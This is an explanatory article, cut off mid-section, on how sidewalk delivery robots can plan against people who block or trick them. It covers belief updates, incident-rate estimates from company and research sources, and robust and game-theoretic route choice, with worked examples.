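# Planning for delivery robots that people try to trick

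## How a delivery robot makes decisions, and what a trick does to them

A delivery robot is a small wheeled vehicle that carries food or parcels along the sidewalk to customers, mostly without a driver. Serve Robotics, one of the larger American operators, had over 2,000 of them at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May 2026 that the model Avride builds for Uber Eats weighs about 150 pounds. It travels at roughly 5 miles per hour, according to Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas*. The robots share the sidewalk with pedestrians, most of whom walk past, though some help and a few interfere.

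The planner is the part of the software that picks the robot's next action. It normally has to deal with imperfect sensors and changing streets. A person trying to trick the robot adds a different problem, because they can watch what the robot does and adjust their actions in response.

### One delivery, decision by decision

A Serve robot starts its day at a depot. When an order arrives, it drives to the restaurant, waits outside and notifies the staff, who load the cargo bin. The planner then chooses a route and revises it if the robot meets construction or a blocked path. Megan Jensen, who heads autonomous delivery operations at Uber, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March that if weather or sidewalk conditions rule out a trip, the robot stays where it is and a human courier takes the order.

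At each street, the robot must decide whether to cross or yield. Slowing down takes a few more seconds but gives its sensors time to detect what drivers are about to do. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) use this trade-off to introduce their survey of robot planning, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*. A wrong decision can lead to a collision. A video in FOX 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia* shows a robot entering a crosswalk against the signal and a truck hitting it. Some crossings have a button that the robot cannot press, so some models ask a passer-by to press it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Crowbar attacks, kid mischief, dog pee* (2022).

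Jacobs writes in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* that between crossings, Serve's software slows the robot near pedestrians and turns it slightly to signal its direction. Passing pedestrians is hard even when nobody is trying to trick the robot. *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026) reports results for a learned driving policy on real routes of 20 to 400 metres, with a pedestrian walking across the robot's path twice on each. The robot reached its goal 90% of the time but avoided the pedestrian only 76% of the time, and a human had to take over four times on the longest route.

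At the destination, a Serve robot usually only has to find a place to stop, because customers come out to the curb. The customer then unlocks the bin through the delivery app or with a code on the screen, and releasing the cargo is the only decision on the trip that the robot cannot reverse.

At any point, the robot can also call a remote operator, who can see through its sensors and take control. Serve's operators help at intersections and in places the robot cannot navigate. Each operator covers several robots at once, so every call takes attention that another robot may need.

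### States, beliefs and the update

All of these decisions have the same form. The state, written s, is everything about the situation that matters to the choice, such as where the robot is, whether a gate ahead is open and whether the man in front is about to move. An action, written a, is something the robot can do, like drive on, wait or call the operator. Each pair of state and action has a cost, a number that is higher when the result is worse. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) also uses costs, while Lauri and colleagues use rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

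The robot cannot observe the state directly. It gets observations, written o, from cameras and other sensors, which can be wrong. So the planner maintains a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief, and the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

Two more ingredients complete the model. The transition model T(s' | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s' when the robot takes action a in state s. The observation model O(o | s', a) is the probability of observing o once the state is s'. Together with a starting belief, all this makes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

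b'(s') ∝ O(o | s', a) Σ T(s' | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all the old states s gives the predicted probability of each new state after the action. The factor O then weights each probability by how well that state fits the observation. The sign ∝ means the results still need to be divided by their total so that they add up to 1.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a robot's shortest route to a customer goes through a courtyard gate. Based on past trips, the planner starts with a belief of 0.8 that the gate is open. The robot drives for a minute to a corner where its camera can see the gate. During that minute, an open gate swings shut with probability 0.1, and somebody opens a shut gate with probability 0.2. The predicted probability that the gate is open is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the probability that it is shut is 0.24.

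Now the camera returns "shut". It does so 80% of the time when the gate is shut and 10% of the time when it is open. Multiplying these rates by the robot's prior beliefs gives weights of 0.1 × 0.76 = 0.076 for open and 0.8 × 0.24 = 0.192 for shut. Dividing each weight by their total of 0.268 gives a belief of 0.28 that the gate is open and 0.72 that it is shut.

From the corner, the route through the gate takes 4 minutes and the route round the block takes 9. If the robot tries the gate, finds it shut and comes back to go round, the trip takes 14. Before the camera reading, trying the gate would take 4 × 0.76 + 14 × 0.24 = 6.4 minutes on average, which is faster than going round. After the reading, the average rises to about 11.2 minutes, so the robot goes round instead.

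A real sidewalk has far more than two states, but the rule for updating the belief stays the same. Lauri and colleagues note that exact solution methods work for problems with a few dozen states, and that larger problems need approximations, such as planning only from the current belief instead of for every belief that might arise.

### Chance does not respond, an opponent does

In March 2026, two delivery robots crashed into glass bus shelters in Chicago within three days. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that three sensors failed at the same moment in the first crash. In the second, dull light made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator chose to steer through the shelter. Serve, whose robot had the first crash, updated its software to make its robots slow down near bus shelters. This kind of fix can keep working because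 glass doesn't change in response to what the robots do.

A person may well change tactics in response to a repair, which is how an opponent differs from bad luck. An opponent is someone who chooses actions to make the robot do worse, so they pick the obstacle or misleading observation that does the most harm given the robot's policy. Chance produces these at some rate regardless of the policy.

We can measure the difference in minutes by comparing three cases at the gate. In the first, the latch jams at random on one day in five and stays jammed all day. In the second, the latch works, but on one day in five somebody waits by the gate and pushes it shut as the robot arrives. In the third, this person is there every day. The robot can follow one of three policies: try the gate first, look from the corner and go round if the camera returns "shut", or always go round.

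| Policy | Latch jams one day in five | Person shuts the gate one day in five | Person shuts the gate every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try the gate first | 6.0 min | 6.0 min | 14.0 min |
| Look, then choose | 5.6 min | 6.3 min | 13.5 min |
| Always go round | 9.0 min | 9.0 min | 9.0 min |

In both of the first two cases, a robot that always tries the gate finds it shut on 20 days in 100, so its log of arrivals is the same. The best policy is different, however. If the latch is jammed, the robot should look first, because the gate will still be as the camera saw it from the corner. If a person is waiting to shut the gate, they leave it open while the robot looks and close it afterwards, so even a correct camera reading doesn't help. Looking is then slightly worse than not looking, because the camera occasionally reports an open gate as shut and sends the robot on an unnecessary detour.

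A POMDP can model a person who does the same thing every day, because the designer can write into T that the gate shuts when the robot approaches. Similarly, in the Tag problem, a standard exercise that Lauri and colleagues describe, the robot chases a moving opponent whose position is part of the state. But T is fixed before planning starts, so it can describe someone who reacts to the robot's action but not someone who finds out what the new policy is and picks a new way to defeat it. The 9 minutes in the last column are correct only if the person stays at the gate instead of walking over to the other entrance.

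The same contrast appears in computer science in the Canadian traveller problem, in which a traveller crosses a road map and learns that a road is blocked only on reaching it. According to *Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (2012), Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the problem in 1991 in two versions. In the stochastic version, each road has a known probability of being blocked. *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (2015) states that each road's state, like that of the jammed latch, is fixed for the whole trip and the traveller discovers it only on arrival. In the adversarial version, the blockages occur wherever they hurt the traveller most.

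An adversary who could block every road would defeat any policy, so the problem is useful only if the adversary's power is limited. *Optimal UGV-UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths* (2026) summarises one variant, which allows at most k blocked roads. With k = 1, a robot that finds the gate shut knows the way round is clear, and it loses at most 14 minutes. Choosing a formal model includes deciding how much power to give the adversary.

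### Force, and four kinds of trick

Some people interfere with delivery robots without tricking them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that a passer-by kicked over an Uber Eats robot 18 days after the service began in Philadelphia. Within three weeks of the launch, Billy Penn (2026) found videos of people sitting on the robots and spraying them with graffiti. Others try to steal the robot or its cargo.

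A planner can do little against force except report an attack and keep the robot away from places and times where attacks happen. The remaining protection comes from hardware and staff. Serve fits its outdoor robots with locked bins, alarms and location tracking. Avride says an attempted theft alerts a remote operator, who then looks through the robot's sensors.

Tricks are different because they work through the robot's own decisions, which means that a better policy can weaken them. There are four kinds.

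Blocking means standing or moving where the robot's own rules make it stop. *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, did this in Philadelphia for months to protest the loss of delivery jobs, until police arrested her on 14 October 2026. She would hold a robot up for 10 or 15 minutes, "moving as it does", according to HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*. She is an opponent only in the technical sense, which implies no malice. She did not need to study the robot to learn its policy, because a 2020 Pennsylvania law requires delivery robots to give way to pedestrians (Hindustan Times, *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*). Blocking misleads the robot only in that its planner treats someone who means to stay as a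 pedestrian who will soon move on.

People make false statements to change the robot's course. They may say that the gate is locked, that the customer has moved, or that they are the customer. Such statements matter more as robots talk to people more. A robot that asks for help at a crossing already depends on a stranger's good will, which it does not always get. In a video that MotorBiscuit describes, a man responded to such a request by shouting a sincere complaint that the robot had taken a human's job.

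In a staged scene, somebody arranges objects, signs or people so that the planner draws the wrong conclusion even though the robot's sensors work correctly. The Los Angeles Times mentions barricades that pranksters set up in front of robots. On camera, a prank like this can look much like an accidental obstruction. The same article describes one on the UCLA campus, where a heap of discarded electric scooters held up a group of robots, and students who tried to clear a path delayed them further by walking back and forth in front of them.

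Feints exploit what the robot has learned. Somebody could hold the courtyard gate shut every day for a week, until the planner's estimate of the chance that it is open is so low that the robot stops trying it. Each later trip then takes 9 minutes instead of 4, even with nobody at the gate, and because the robot no longer goes there, it collects no evidence that would correct the estimate. No feint against a delivery robot seems to be on public record so far. Feints are possible because of how learning systems work, so the design should account for them, though it is less certain how much they matter in practice than it is for blocking.

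### Aims that compete

Resisting tricks is hard because the robot must also serve several aims that conflict with one another. If nothing else mattered, it could stay in the depot. The robot should hurt nobody, including the person trying to trick it. It should deliver the food on time and intact. It should also be considerate towards the many people around it who mean no harm.

In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) put prices on most of these aims. They simulated 100 popcorn deliveries with each of seven navigation methods and charged every run for electricity, repairs, refunds for late or spoiled orders, damage to property and injury to pedestrians. Injury was the largest running cost, at $9.30 to $29.89 per run depending on the method. Speed conflicted with protecting the cargo. A method tuned to keep moving averaged 1.26 metres per second and spoiled 29% of its orders, while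 one trained on recordings of people driving smoothly averaged 1.10 and spoiled 10%.

All seven methods lost money in simulations with assumed prices. The method with the smallest loss, $15.75 per run, barely moved, ran out of time on 91% of its runs and met the delivery standard on none. This suggests that if the model charges too little for a failed delivery, the planner will favour keeping the robot still, which is what a blocker wants.

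If a planner assigns dollar costs to both injury and delay, a long enough delay can outweigh the risk of hurting someone. For example, if a minute's delay costs 50 cents and the planner puts the expected injury cost of edging forward against a person at $5, edging forward becomes cheaper once the planner predicts more than ten further minutes of blocking. A patient prankster could then provoke the robot into pushing someone. It is safer to rule out contact with people, however much delay it would save. Serve's automatic emergency brake works this way, overriding even a remote operator's command when a collision threatens. Such a limit lets anyone willing to stand still stop the robot, and designers probably have to accept that.

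The cost list of Kim and colleagues includes no penalty for a robot that gets in somebody's way without touching them. Yet MJ Burk Chun, a co-founder of Serve, told Fortune (2025) that more people will walk beside a robot than will ever receive a delivery from one, and that "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do." *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (Disability Scoop, 2025) reports that in September 2025 a delivery robot in West Hollywood kept swerving into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and uses a mobility scooter. The robot then braked, and the two collided. Chaney's video of the incident drew more than 26 million views in under two weeks.

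A planner may receive nearly the same observations from a man on a scooter who stays close in front of the robot as from a protester who is blocking it. If the robot treats the man as an opponent, by sounding an alarm or trying to slip past, it wrongs someone who only wanted to get down the street. If it gives way to everybody, the protester succeeds every time. Which mistake does more harm on a given street depends on how many people there are trying to block the robot and how many are just trying to get somewhere.

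## Estimating who interferes and how often

Nobody seems to have published a count of either group for any street. The planner still needs a starting estimate, called a prior, because until the robot has observed something about the person in front of it, it can only rely on data from earlier encounters. There is little public evidence for setting the prior, and most of that evidence comes from the companies that run the robots.

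### Company figures

The oldest figure comes from Felipe Chavez, chief executive of Kiwibot, a start-up whose robots delivered on the UC Berkeley campus. He gave the count in 2020, and Wilkins repeats it in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*. In April 2026, Ali Kashani, chief executive of Serve, gave one figure to Semafor for *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026) and another to Business Insider for *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026). He added a third in June in *Building Robots in Public* (Kashani, 2026). The head of Starship, which runs more than 2,700 robots in seven countries, also spoke to Business Insider.

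| Company and date | Event | Count | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwibot, 2020 | Vandalism during a delivery | About 1,600 in the first 80,000 deliveries | 2% | Wilkins |
| Serve, April 2026 | Somebody kicks, rides or defaces the robot | "less than 1% of 100,000 trips" | Under 1% | Semafor |
| Serve, April 2026 | Delivery not completed, for any reason | 11 in 10,000 deliveries | 0.11% | Business Insider |
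| Serve, June 2026 | Order picked up but not delivered | Not given | 0.2% | Kashani |
| Starship, April 2026 | Theft of a robot | None in over nine million deliveries | 0% | Business Insider |

These rates are hard to compare because each company chose what to count. If one passer-by kicks a Serve robot over and another stands it up again, the trip belongs in the second row but not in the third. The third row also includes robots that fell over on their own and trips that failed because of infrastructure problems. The drop from Kiwibot's 2% to Serve's under 1% may therefore reflect only a different city, a sturdier machine or a narrower definition, and it doesn't show that people have become kinder to robots.

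Nobody outside the companies can check the figures, and a company that wants permission to operate in more cities has a reason to report low ones. Starship's chief executive told Business Insider that interference is too rare for the company to track as a major metric, so it has no rate to offer. Coco, another American operator, called abuse "immaterial to the business", which describes the cost of repairs but is little help in estimating how often people get in a robot's way.

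Still, the third row sets an upper limit. In that sample, interference ended at most 11 deliveries in 10,000, even if it caused every failure. If other fleets are similar, a designer can expect most interference to cause delays and repairs without preventing the delivery.

News reports can't show how often people interfere with delivery robots. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, cites an analyst's estimate of roughly 5,000 delivery robots in the United States. It describes a handful of attacks over the past year, including one by a man in Miami who tried to throw a robot off a bridge. Dividing the attacks by the robots would give a meaningless rate. If each robot made ten trips a day, an assumed figure, and people interfered with 1% of trips, there would be 500 incidents a day. Almost none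 would reach a newspaper. Few would reach the police, since robots can't report incidents themselves and Kashani says Serve very rarely calls the police.

### Tricks that leave no damage

None of these figures separates trickery from force, and no public dataset appears to do so. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, has a page titled *Serve Robotics delivery robot* that lists a collision with a driverless taxi and one of the Chicago bus shelter crashes, neither of which was caused by a passer-by.

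Two studies of people's behaviour around the robots come closer to an estimate. For *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022), graduate students followed Kiwibot robots at a distance for 12 hours in October 2021, nine in downtown San José and three at a shopping mall. People most often took pictures, and the second most common reaction was "messing with the robot". This category included people who got in the robot's way while photographing it and people who deliberately stepped in front of it to see what would happen. A few kept stepping in front of it or followed it for a while. Nobody threw anything at a robot or vandalised one.

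Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, analysed 117 TikTok videos they had collected in November 2022. Six people in the videos stepped in front of a robot on purpose to test it. One of the six pretended to tie their shoelaces to hide the test from the robot, one of the few recorded attempts to deceive a delivery robot. In eight other cases people played with the robot: five chased it, two pretended to kick it and one put a drinks can on its lid.

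Both studies found more blocking than violence, while the company figures mostly record violence. This is probably because standing in front of a robot for ten seconds breaks nothing, so it doesn't appear in the repair records. A designer therefore shouldn't estimate tricks as a fraction of the vandalism rate, since brief blocking could easily be more common than vandalism. No figures are available for how often people use false statements, staged scenes or feints.

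The designer therefore has to estimate a separate rate for each kind of trick, starting with a wide range and narrowing it with the fleet's logs. These logs help only if remote operators record why a robot stopped for a long time and whether anyone who blocked it seemed to do so on purpose.

A wide range for the interference rate is often good enough. At the courtyard gate from the earlier example, trying the gate takes 4 minutes if nobody interferes and 14 if somebody shuts it, while going round always takes 9. If somebody shuts the gate on a fraction p of days, trying it takes 4 + 10p minutes on average, so going round is better only if p is above one half. A designer who can only say that the rate is between 0.1% and 10% already knows that the robot should try the gate. Narrowing the range is worth the effort only when the best policy changes somewhere inside it.

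### Why people do it

Research on motives helps predict what somebody will do next, because a person who wants to see a reaction will behave differently from one who wants the food. It doesn't show how often people interfere.

The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 23 children aged five to nine who had seriously mistreated a robot in a Japanese shopping mall. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed the abuse. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* reports that 74% of the children described the robot as human-like and only 13% as machine-like. Half believed they were causing it stress or pain, which evidently did not stop them. Because the researchers interviewed only children who had attacked the robot, we cannot estimate from these interviews what share of passing children would do so. It was also a social robot, built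 to interact with people in a way that a delivery robot is not.

Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist, studied adults' willingness to kick a food delivery robot in four experiments for her doctoral dissertation at Temple University. She distinguished two motives (Temple Now, 2026). In moral violence, the attacker thinks the robot deserves it, for example because it is slow or in the way. In instrumental violence, the attacker hopes to gain something, such as money, status or attention. Some participants imagined a malfunctioning robot and others imagined an offer of $100. Ouellette told Billy Penn that she had expected the malfunction to provoke more aggression, but the money did. In a survey of college students, one in five said they would consider aggression for $100, according to The Business Times.

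Giving the robot human-like features did not protect it from aggression, and telling participants that robots take people's jobs did not make them more aggressive. *From Fiction to Friction* (Ouellette, 2025), an earlier summary of two of the experiments, does report more aggression when the robot was described in dehumanizing terms. These results are compatible, because a dehumanizing description could raise aggression even if human-like features don't lower it.

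Using the one-in-five figure as a prior would be a mistake, because these experiments measured what people said they would do, and passers-by are rarely offered $100 to kick a robot. The food in the bin or the views on a video may have a similar effect, but nobody has tested how much they are worth to a passer-by.

Some attackers have political aims. *Robot Vandalism* (2026), a human-robot interaction conference paper, examines three attacks: the burning of Waymo's driverless cars in Los Angeles in 2025, the vandalism of a security robot in San Francisco in 2017 and the destruction of the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT in Philadelphia in 2015. It argues that some such acts are part of wider social and political conflicts, so explanations based only on the attacker's psychology or the robot's design are incomplete. Three well-known cases cannot show how common this is, and none of them involved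 a delivery robot. But people have also targeted delivery robots in protest. Wilkins reports that vandals in Sheffield sprayed "off our streets" on two of them, and Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor in Philadelphia, blocked robots to protest lost jobs.

Her case does not necessarily contradict Ouellette's finding that stories about job losses made no difference. An experiment measures the average effect across participants, while a single determined person can cause most of the interference on a street.

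### Five working types

The planner can use this research to sort people who interfere into types, which here means hidden characteristics that affect how they act. The table lists five types. Its third column is partly inference, because the studies record few people long enough to show what they do next.

| Type | Aim | Likely interference | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | To see how the robot reacts | Steps in front once or twice, then leaves | Alexander; Yu and colleagues |
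| Playful | Fun, often in front of friends | Chases the robot, blocks it repeatedly or puts obstacles in its path | Yu and colleagues; the interviews with children |
| Annoyed | To get past, or to punish the robot for being in the way | Shouts, shoves or kicks, and has little reason to trick it | Ouellette's moral violence |
| Protesting | To stop the service or draw attention to a cause | Blocks for a long time and comes back | Marvin; *Robot Vandalism* |
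| Seeking gain | Food, money or a paying audience | Pretends to be the customer, or stages a scene to film | Ouellette's instrumental violence |

The boundaries between types are loose. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming a robot onto the pavement and captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI," which drew nearly 2.5 million views. They may have been protesting, having fun and looking for an audience at once. A person can also change type. William Gude, a Los Angeles resident who films himself swearing at delivery robots for nearly half a million followers, told Business Insider that he sometimes stands fallen ones upright as a public service. It is safer to use a type to describe one encounter than to label a person permanently.

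The table omits the largest groups because they don't interfere. Most people pass by, and many help. The robots in San José got stuck nine times and tipped over three times during nine hours of observation, and bystanders rescued them every time. In the videos that Yu and colleagues collected, people helped 13 of 14 robots in difficulty, and 11 people tried to direct a robot by speaking or gesturing. A model with only the five types would treat each of these helpers as an opponent.

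### Three corrections

Suppose that a designer now has a rough incident rate and a list of types. Three errors can still make the prior badly wrong.

Interference with delivery robots is far more common in viral videos than on the street, because people post what surprises them. For example, suppose somebody interferes with 100 of 10,000 deliveries, and bystanders post a video of one in five of those but only one in 2,000 of the others. That produces 20 videos of interference and about 5 of ordinary trips, so interference appears in 80% of the videos but only 1% of the deliveries. Correcting for this would require knowing how much more likely people are to post a trip with interference than an ordinary one, which nobody has measured.

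The study of TikTok videos has the same bias. The team searched for delivery robots together with the words "lost" and "why", which favours videos of robots in trouble, and four of the six people who tested a robot were either filming or aware of the camera. Videos are a good source for identifying the tricks people try, but a poor basis for estimating how often they try them. Oravec's *Rage against robots* suggests that shared videos of attacks can also prompt others to copy them, so a widely viewed prank is a reason to raise the estimate for that prank for a while.

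The second error is using one average everywhere. In San José, the mall accounted for almost 40% of the recorded observations but only a quarter of the hours, or about twice as many observations per hour as downtown. The observations include every kind of encounter, not only interference, but more encounters give more people the chance to interfere. Timing matters too. Several of the attacks in news reports happened late at night, including one after a World Series game and another after St. Patrick's Day weekend celebrations.

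Interference can become more or less frequent as people get used to the robots. People in Philadelphia began abusing the robots soon after the launch, and Donald Hantula, a psychologist at Temple, told Billy Penn that the robots attract vandals partly because they are new. Curious people presumably lose interest after a few encounters. But Naomi Fitter, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, warned in Business Insider that attitudes could sour with exposure, especially if robots block people's way. So as a service ages, more of the interference may come from annoyed people and less from curious ones.

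An average interference rate can hide large differences. In a hypothetical fleet, people interfere with 20 of 1,000 deliveries, a rate of 2%. If 9 of those incidents occur in 900 daytime deliveries and 11 in 100 late-night deliveries, the rates are 1% by day and 11% late at night. A planner that uses 2% for both overestimates the daytime risk by a factor of two and underestimates the late-night risk by a factor of more than five.

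Splitting the data like this leaves few deliveries in each group, which makes the rates unreliable. The usual remedy is to blend the local count with the overall rate:

estimate = (m × r + k) / (m + n)

Here r is the overall rate, k is the number of incidents in n local deliveries, and m is the weight the designer gives the overall rate, measured in deliveries. With r at 2% and m at 50, a new neighbourhood with 3 incidents in its first 30 deliveries gets an estimate of (1 + 3) / (50 + 30), or 5%. The raw local rate is 10%, but three incidents may be bad luck. As n grows, the estimate moves closer to the local rate. If neighbourhoods differ a lot, the designer should choose a smaller m so that this happens sooner.

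After 500 deliveries with no incidents, the same formula gives 1 / 550, or about 0.2%, where the raw rate would be zero. Using zero would be a more serious mistake, because under Bayes' rule a type that starts with zero probability stays there even if the robot sees someone of that type interfere. Every type and every kind of trick therefore needs a starting probability above zero, however rare it seems.

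The third error is to use a rate per delivery as a rate per person. Kashani writes that a robot meets "tens of pedestrians" on the way to a customer. If a robot passes 50 people on each trip and somebody interferes on 2% of trips, the rate per person is 0.02 / 50 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. A planner that assigned 2% to every pedestrian would predict about one opponent per trip, when the logs contain about one per 50 trips.

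This division assumes that each incident involves one person and that the robot keeps meeting new people. If two people act together in a typical incident, the figure doubles to 1 in 1,250. If one protester causes all the incidents on a street, the average is wrong for everyone there, because she interferes nearly every time and her neighbours never do. For that street, the planner needs a separate probability that she is out today.

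Even the corrected figure applies only before the robot has observed anything. Suppose a person stops directly in front of the robot, and that one harmless pedestrian in 50 does this to take a photograph or read a phone. Among 2,500 people the robot meets, about 50 harmless ones stop, along with the one who means to interfere. The probability that the person who stopped is an opponent is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%, which is still low but about 50 times higher than before the person stopped.

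The same behaviour is stronger evidence on the invented fleet's late-night trips. The incident rate on those trips is 11% and the robot passes 20 people on each one, so about 1 person in 182 interferes. If harmless people still stop at the same rate, between three and four of the other 181 will stop, and the probability that somebody standing in front of the robot is an opponent rises to about 22%.

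## Choosing a model of the opponent

Besides an estimate of how likely somebody is to interfere, the planner needs a model of what that person will do. Someone who likes to stand at a particular corner stays there whichever way the robot goes, while someone who has studied the robot may move to the route it prefers. The main models differ in how much reasoning they attribute to the person, and those that attribute more usually need more computation and more assumptions.

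An example with invented figures makes the models easier to compare. A robot can reach its customer by two routes. The short route takes 10 minutes, or 30 if somebody is waiting there to stop the robot. The long route takes 15 minutes, or 25 if somebody is waiting there. The delay is shorter on the long route because it is wider, so the robot gets past sooner. The robot picks a route at the start and cannot switch. At most one person is trying to stop it, and they can wait on only one route at a time.

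### Interference as chance

The simplest model treats the person like the jammed latch on the courtyard gate. Interference happens with a fixed probability q, whatever the robot's policy is. The designer builds it into the transition model by mixing two cases:

T(s' | s, a) = (1 − q) T_clear(s' | s, a) + q T_blocked(s' | s, a)

T_clear describes what happens when nobody interferes, and T_blocked describes what happens when somebody does. The planner then solves the problem in the usual way, so the model adds almost no computation.

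If interference happens only on the short route, the long route always takes 15 minutes. The short route takes 10 minutes with probability 1 − q and 30 minutes with probability q, which averages 10 + 20q minutes. The short route is therefore faster on average when q is below 0.25. At the 2% that Kiwibot reported for vandalism, it would average 10.4 minutes.

A model that assumes the person will keep blocking the same route at the same rate fails when the person responds to the robot. Suppose somebody has blocked the short route on 40% of days, so that trips on it average 18 minutes. The planner switches to the long route, expecting trips to take 15 minutes. If the person follows the robot and blocks the long route just as often, and a blocked trip there takes 25 minutes, the average becomes 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 25 = 19 minutes, which is longer than before the switch. A designer can look for this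 response in the fleet's logs, because interference on the long route will rise soon after the robots start using it.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of ways for one agent to predict another, reports that early methods assumed the other agent's behaviour was fixed, to avoid the extra work of tracking changes. This assumption is reasonable for most passers-by, who meet the robot too rarely to adapt to it.

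### Planning for the worst case

Often the designer doesn't know q, only a range that probably contains it. A robust Markov decision process handles this by giving the planner a set of possible transition probabilities for every state and action. The planner chooses the policy that costs least if the worst member of each set turns out to be true. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, compute it with this recursion, where c(s, a) is the immediate cost and V(s) is the lowest cost the robot can guarantee from state s onwards:

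V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s') V(s') ]

The planner works backwards from the end of the trip. For each action, it finds the transition probabilities in the set 𝒫(s, a) that lead to the highest later cost. It then picks the action with the lowest worst-case cost.

Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the required computation grows only by a factor of log(N/ε) for a trip of N steps and a required accuracy of ε. If the set is a list of K scenarios, it grows by a factor of K. These results apply when the planner can observe the state directly, so a robot that must estimate a hidden state needs further approximations.

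The set can come from past data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses the observed history to build a set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, then plans for the worst case in that set. Suppose that in the earlier neighbourhood, with 3 incidents in its first 30 deliveries, all 30 deliveries used the short route. At the raw rate of 10%, the short route averages 12 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2% to 26.5%. At the upper end the short route averages 15.3 minutes, so the robust planner takes the long one. After 30 incidents in 300 deliveries, the raw rate is still 10%, but the upper end falls to about 14%. The worst case for the short route is then 12.8 minutes, so the planner goes back to it.

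Using an interval of probabilities based on past behavior is a sensible way to treat a lack of data, but it protects less well against an opponent, because somebody new may act differently. A designer could instead allow any probability from 0 to 1 on both routes. The short route then has a worst case of 30 minutes and the long route 25, so the robot always takes the long one, even if nobody has ever interfered on the short one. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that sets made of simple intervals can produce very conservative policies.

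Another source of excess caution is an independence assumption called rectangularity. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) explains it using an imagined adversary who observes the robot's policy and then picks the transition probabilities. Under rectangularity, the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't limit their choice for any other. If a route has five gates, the planner prepares for all five to shut, even though one person can only be at one of them. The designer can correct this by adding the person's position to the state, but this makes the problem larger and requires the robot to know or estimate that position.

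Independence also means that the robot gains nothing from being unpredictable. Iyengar proves that a policy without randomness can always achieve the best worst-case result. In the example, a robot that took the short route one time in three would have a worst case of 30 × 1/3 + 25 × 2/3 = 26.7 minutes, compared with 25 if it always took the long route. This calculation assumes that the person is always on whichever route the robot takes.

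### A game against one opponent

In reality, the person has to choose where to wait before they know which way the robot is going. A zero-sum game includes this restriction. One side's loss is the other's gain, so every minute that the robot loses counts as a minute won by the opponent. If the robot takes route i with probability x_i, the opponent waits on route j with probability y_j, and C_ij is the resulting trip time, the robot solves:

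min over x of max over y of Σ x_i C_ij y_j

Let x be the probability that the robot takes the short route. If the opponent waits on the short route, the trip averages 30x + 15(1 − x) = 15 + 15x minutes. If they wait on the long route, it averages 10x + 25(1 − x) = 25 − 15x minutes. Raising x increases the first average and reduces the second, so the worst-case average is lowest when the two are equal, at x = 1/3, where both are 20 minutes.

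| Robot's policy | Nobody waits | Opponent on short route | Opponent on long route | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 10 min | 30 min | 10 min | 30 min |
| Short one time in three | 13.3 min | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Always long | 15 min | 15 min | 25 min | 25 min |

A mixed strategy is a policy that chooses at random with set probabilities. Here it improves the guarantee by 5 minutes over the best fixed choice, because the opponent can't be sure which route the robot will take. The robot uses the long route more often because being caught there adds less delay. The opponent's best reply is to wait on each route half the time. Both routes then take 20 minutes on average, so the robot can't do better by changing how it chooses.

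A policy's exploitability is the gap between its worst result and this guarantee. Always taking the long route has an exploitability of 5 minutes, always taking the short route has 10, and the mixed strategy has none.

The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows that the robot takes the short route one time in three, as long as they don't know which route it will take today. The robot therefore has to choose its route at random for each trip. A fixed rotation of one short trip followed by two long ones would have the right proportions, but anyone who worked out the pattern could catch the robot every time. The guarantee also fails if the opponent can see which way the robot sets off and reach that route before it does. In that case the worst-case model is the right one, and the robot can guarantee only 25 minutes.

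Linear programming, a standard method, quickly solves a game with two routes or a few hundred. But the number of routes grows very fast with the size of the map. A street grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one, so the planner can't list them all and needs a more compact description of the game.

The game also assumes that the opponent wants exactly what hurts the robot. A protester who wants to stop the service comes close. A thief doesn't care about delay and may choose a dark corner where nobody is watching, and a curious person waits wherever they happened to see the robot. Albrecht and Stone describe how chess programs also used to plan against a faultless opponent, until researchers recognised that a program could do better by exploiting real players' limits. The most serious problem for a delivery robot is that the game assumes the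 opponent is always there. On an empty street, the mixed strategy averages 13.3 minutes, while the short route would take 10.

### How much the opponent knows

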